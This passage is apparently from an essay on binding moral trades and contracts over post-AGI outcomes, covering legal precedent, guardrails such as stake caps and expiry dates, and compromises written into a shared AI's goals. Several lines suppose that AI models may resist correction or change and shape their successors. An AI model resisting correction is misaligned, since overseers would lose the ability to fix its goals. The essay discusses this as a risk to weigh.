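The high bar would matter after a change as large as the arrival of AGI. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price, and then war closes the Suez Canal. The voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000, but the owner still has to complete it. International law has a similar rule for excusing states from treaties, and O'Keefe cites a scholar who found no court case in which a state had successfully relied on it.

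Broad standards are closest to what Cotton-Barratt has in mind. American courts have enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because publishers have known standards for that. But one court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because the court had no standard to measure their efforts against. Moral compromises are more like the second case. Ecologists and welfarists disagree about what treating nature well means, so a promise to treat it well settles very little between them and gives whoever interprets it more power than a narrower promise would.

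All these tools assume that the stronger side will obey the law. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises in the past. *Law-Following AI 3* offers a partial answer. If AI systems reliably obeyed the law, a company that owed others a share of its profits could not use its AI to hide the money or corrupt the judges, so people would be more willing to sign such agreements in advance.

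### What guardrails save and what they cost

Tests of understanding could stop people from giving up things whose value they don't grasp. Moorhouse compares deciding how strict to make these tests to disputes over euthanasia and organ donation, in which reasonable people disagree about how far to protect others from their own choices. A test might have helped Russians who didn't know what a share was, but not those who sold because they needed the cash. A test also can't check for knowledge that nobody has, so the Spanish and Portuguese negotiators would have passed any test their contemporaries could write. Whoever designs the test can also use it to keep people with unpopular moral views out of the market.

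A cap on stakes works even when nobody understands the future. Moorhouse suggests that people might stake no more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. In the insurance example, the conservationist could then give up at most 10 units if resources were plentiful, and the utilitarian at most 1 if they were scarce. If they settled on 5 and 1, the deal would be worth 2 units to the utilitarian instead of 11, and 0.7 to the conservationist instead of 3.9. The cap would eliminate more than 80 percent of the gain, but it may still be worthwhile if AI does most of the work and people can no longer earn back what they lose.

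Voiding clauses preserve more of the gain. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but rarely because of poor judgment. Moorhouse would let a later AI model cancel deals on wider grounds. The model would have to tell real mistakes from bad luck, and the loser would always claim a mistake. But even if the conservationist always pays in the insurance deal and the model sometimes wrongly excuses the utilitarian, the conservationist should still sign unless that happens more than 39 percent of the time. A greater danger is that whoever controls the model can undo any deal they dislike.

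Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Moorhouse thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. Members later negotiated mining rules, but Australia and France decided not to bring them into force and pushed for a ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. If the members had fixed mining rules in 1959, switching to a ban would have been much harder.

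The disadvantage of expiry is that the new terms will reflect the power each side has by then. If the United States and China signed an even split that expired when one of them had a 95 percent chance of winning the race, the weaker side's share could fall from 5,000 units to about 1,850. Both sides would also have a reason to race as the expiry date approached. O'Keefe suggests writing the contract so that the stronger party faces a heavy penalty if renegotiation fails.

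The old terms could also stay in force until both sides accept new ones. This protects the weaker side, but it also lets anyone who benefits from a mistake block its correction. The Antarctic mining ban strikes a balance between these dangers. Until 2048, members can lift it only by unanimous agreement. After that, the ban doesn't expire, but any full member can request a review conference, and strict conditions for lifting the ban will still apply.

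### Reversible swaps and lasting compromises

Victoria and Paul need none of these guardrails. Either can leave at any time, and they talk about the deal once a year. If Victoria decides that animals matter less than she thought, she has lost a few hundred dollars and helped some poor people. Rebecca and Christopher can't get their $2,000 back from Oxfam, but they can do something else with their money next year. Delaying deals like these until people have finished thinking about ethics would be a mistake, because people can learn from trying them at little risk.

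Some deals can't be reversed even if the parties have a right to leave. If the ecologists and welfarists removed half the world's insect species and then canceled their agreement, the insects would still be gone. People should therefore ask both how hard a deal would be to end and how hard its effects would be to undo. Compromises about a shared AI's goals can be hard to end and hard to undo, because the AI may resist correction and may act on a large scale.

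Some people want to write a compromise into an AI anyway. One commenter on Moorhouse's proposal would prefer that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence rather than divide the universe, because two separate powers might fight or threaten each other. The two countries could agree on a process of moral reflection and let the AI follow it. Each side presumably believes that honest reflection would favor its own values, so both might expect to gain. This is the cake bet on a much larger scale, and one side could end up with nothing it recognizes as its own. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, would rather the two countries first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

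Settling everything at once by a fairer method would be just as unwise. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* gives a binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future as an example of a plan that would not realistically work. Such a vote would share power widely, but it would lock in the opinions people held that day.

Companies are already making smaller decisions of this kind. *Carving up the Future* points out that assumptions in published principles for AI models may influence later decisions, especially if the models resist change or help to design their successors. Under Anthropic's principles, for instance, Claude is now asked to consider the welfare of all sentient beings. Companies can still rewrite their principles, but this will be harder if they hand the task to the models.

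Early agreements are safest when they divide decision-making power without specifying how it will be used. Moorhouse suggests limiting early deals to who owns resources, not what the owners will do with them. *Carving up the Future* would add bans on a few outcomes that almost everyone wants to rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators. The ecologists and welfarists could agree today that each camp will control half of the wild land and that neither may exterminate a species without the other's consent. They would give up some of the gains from a single plan, but they could still adopt that plan later, once they knew whether insects suffer.
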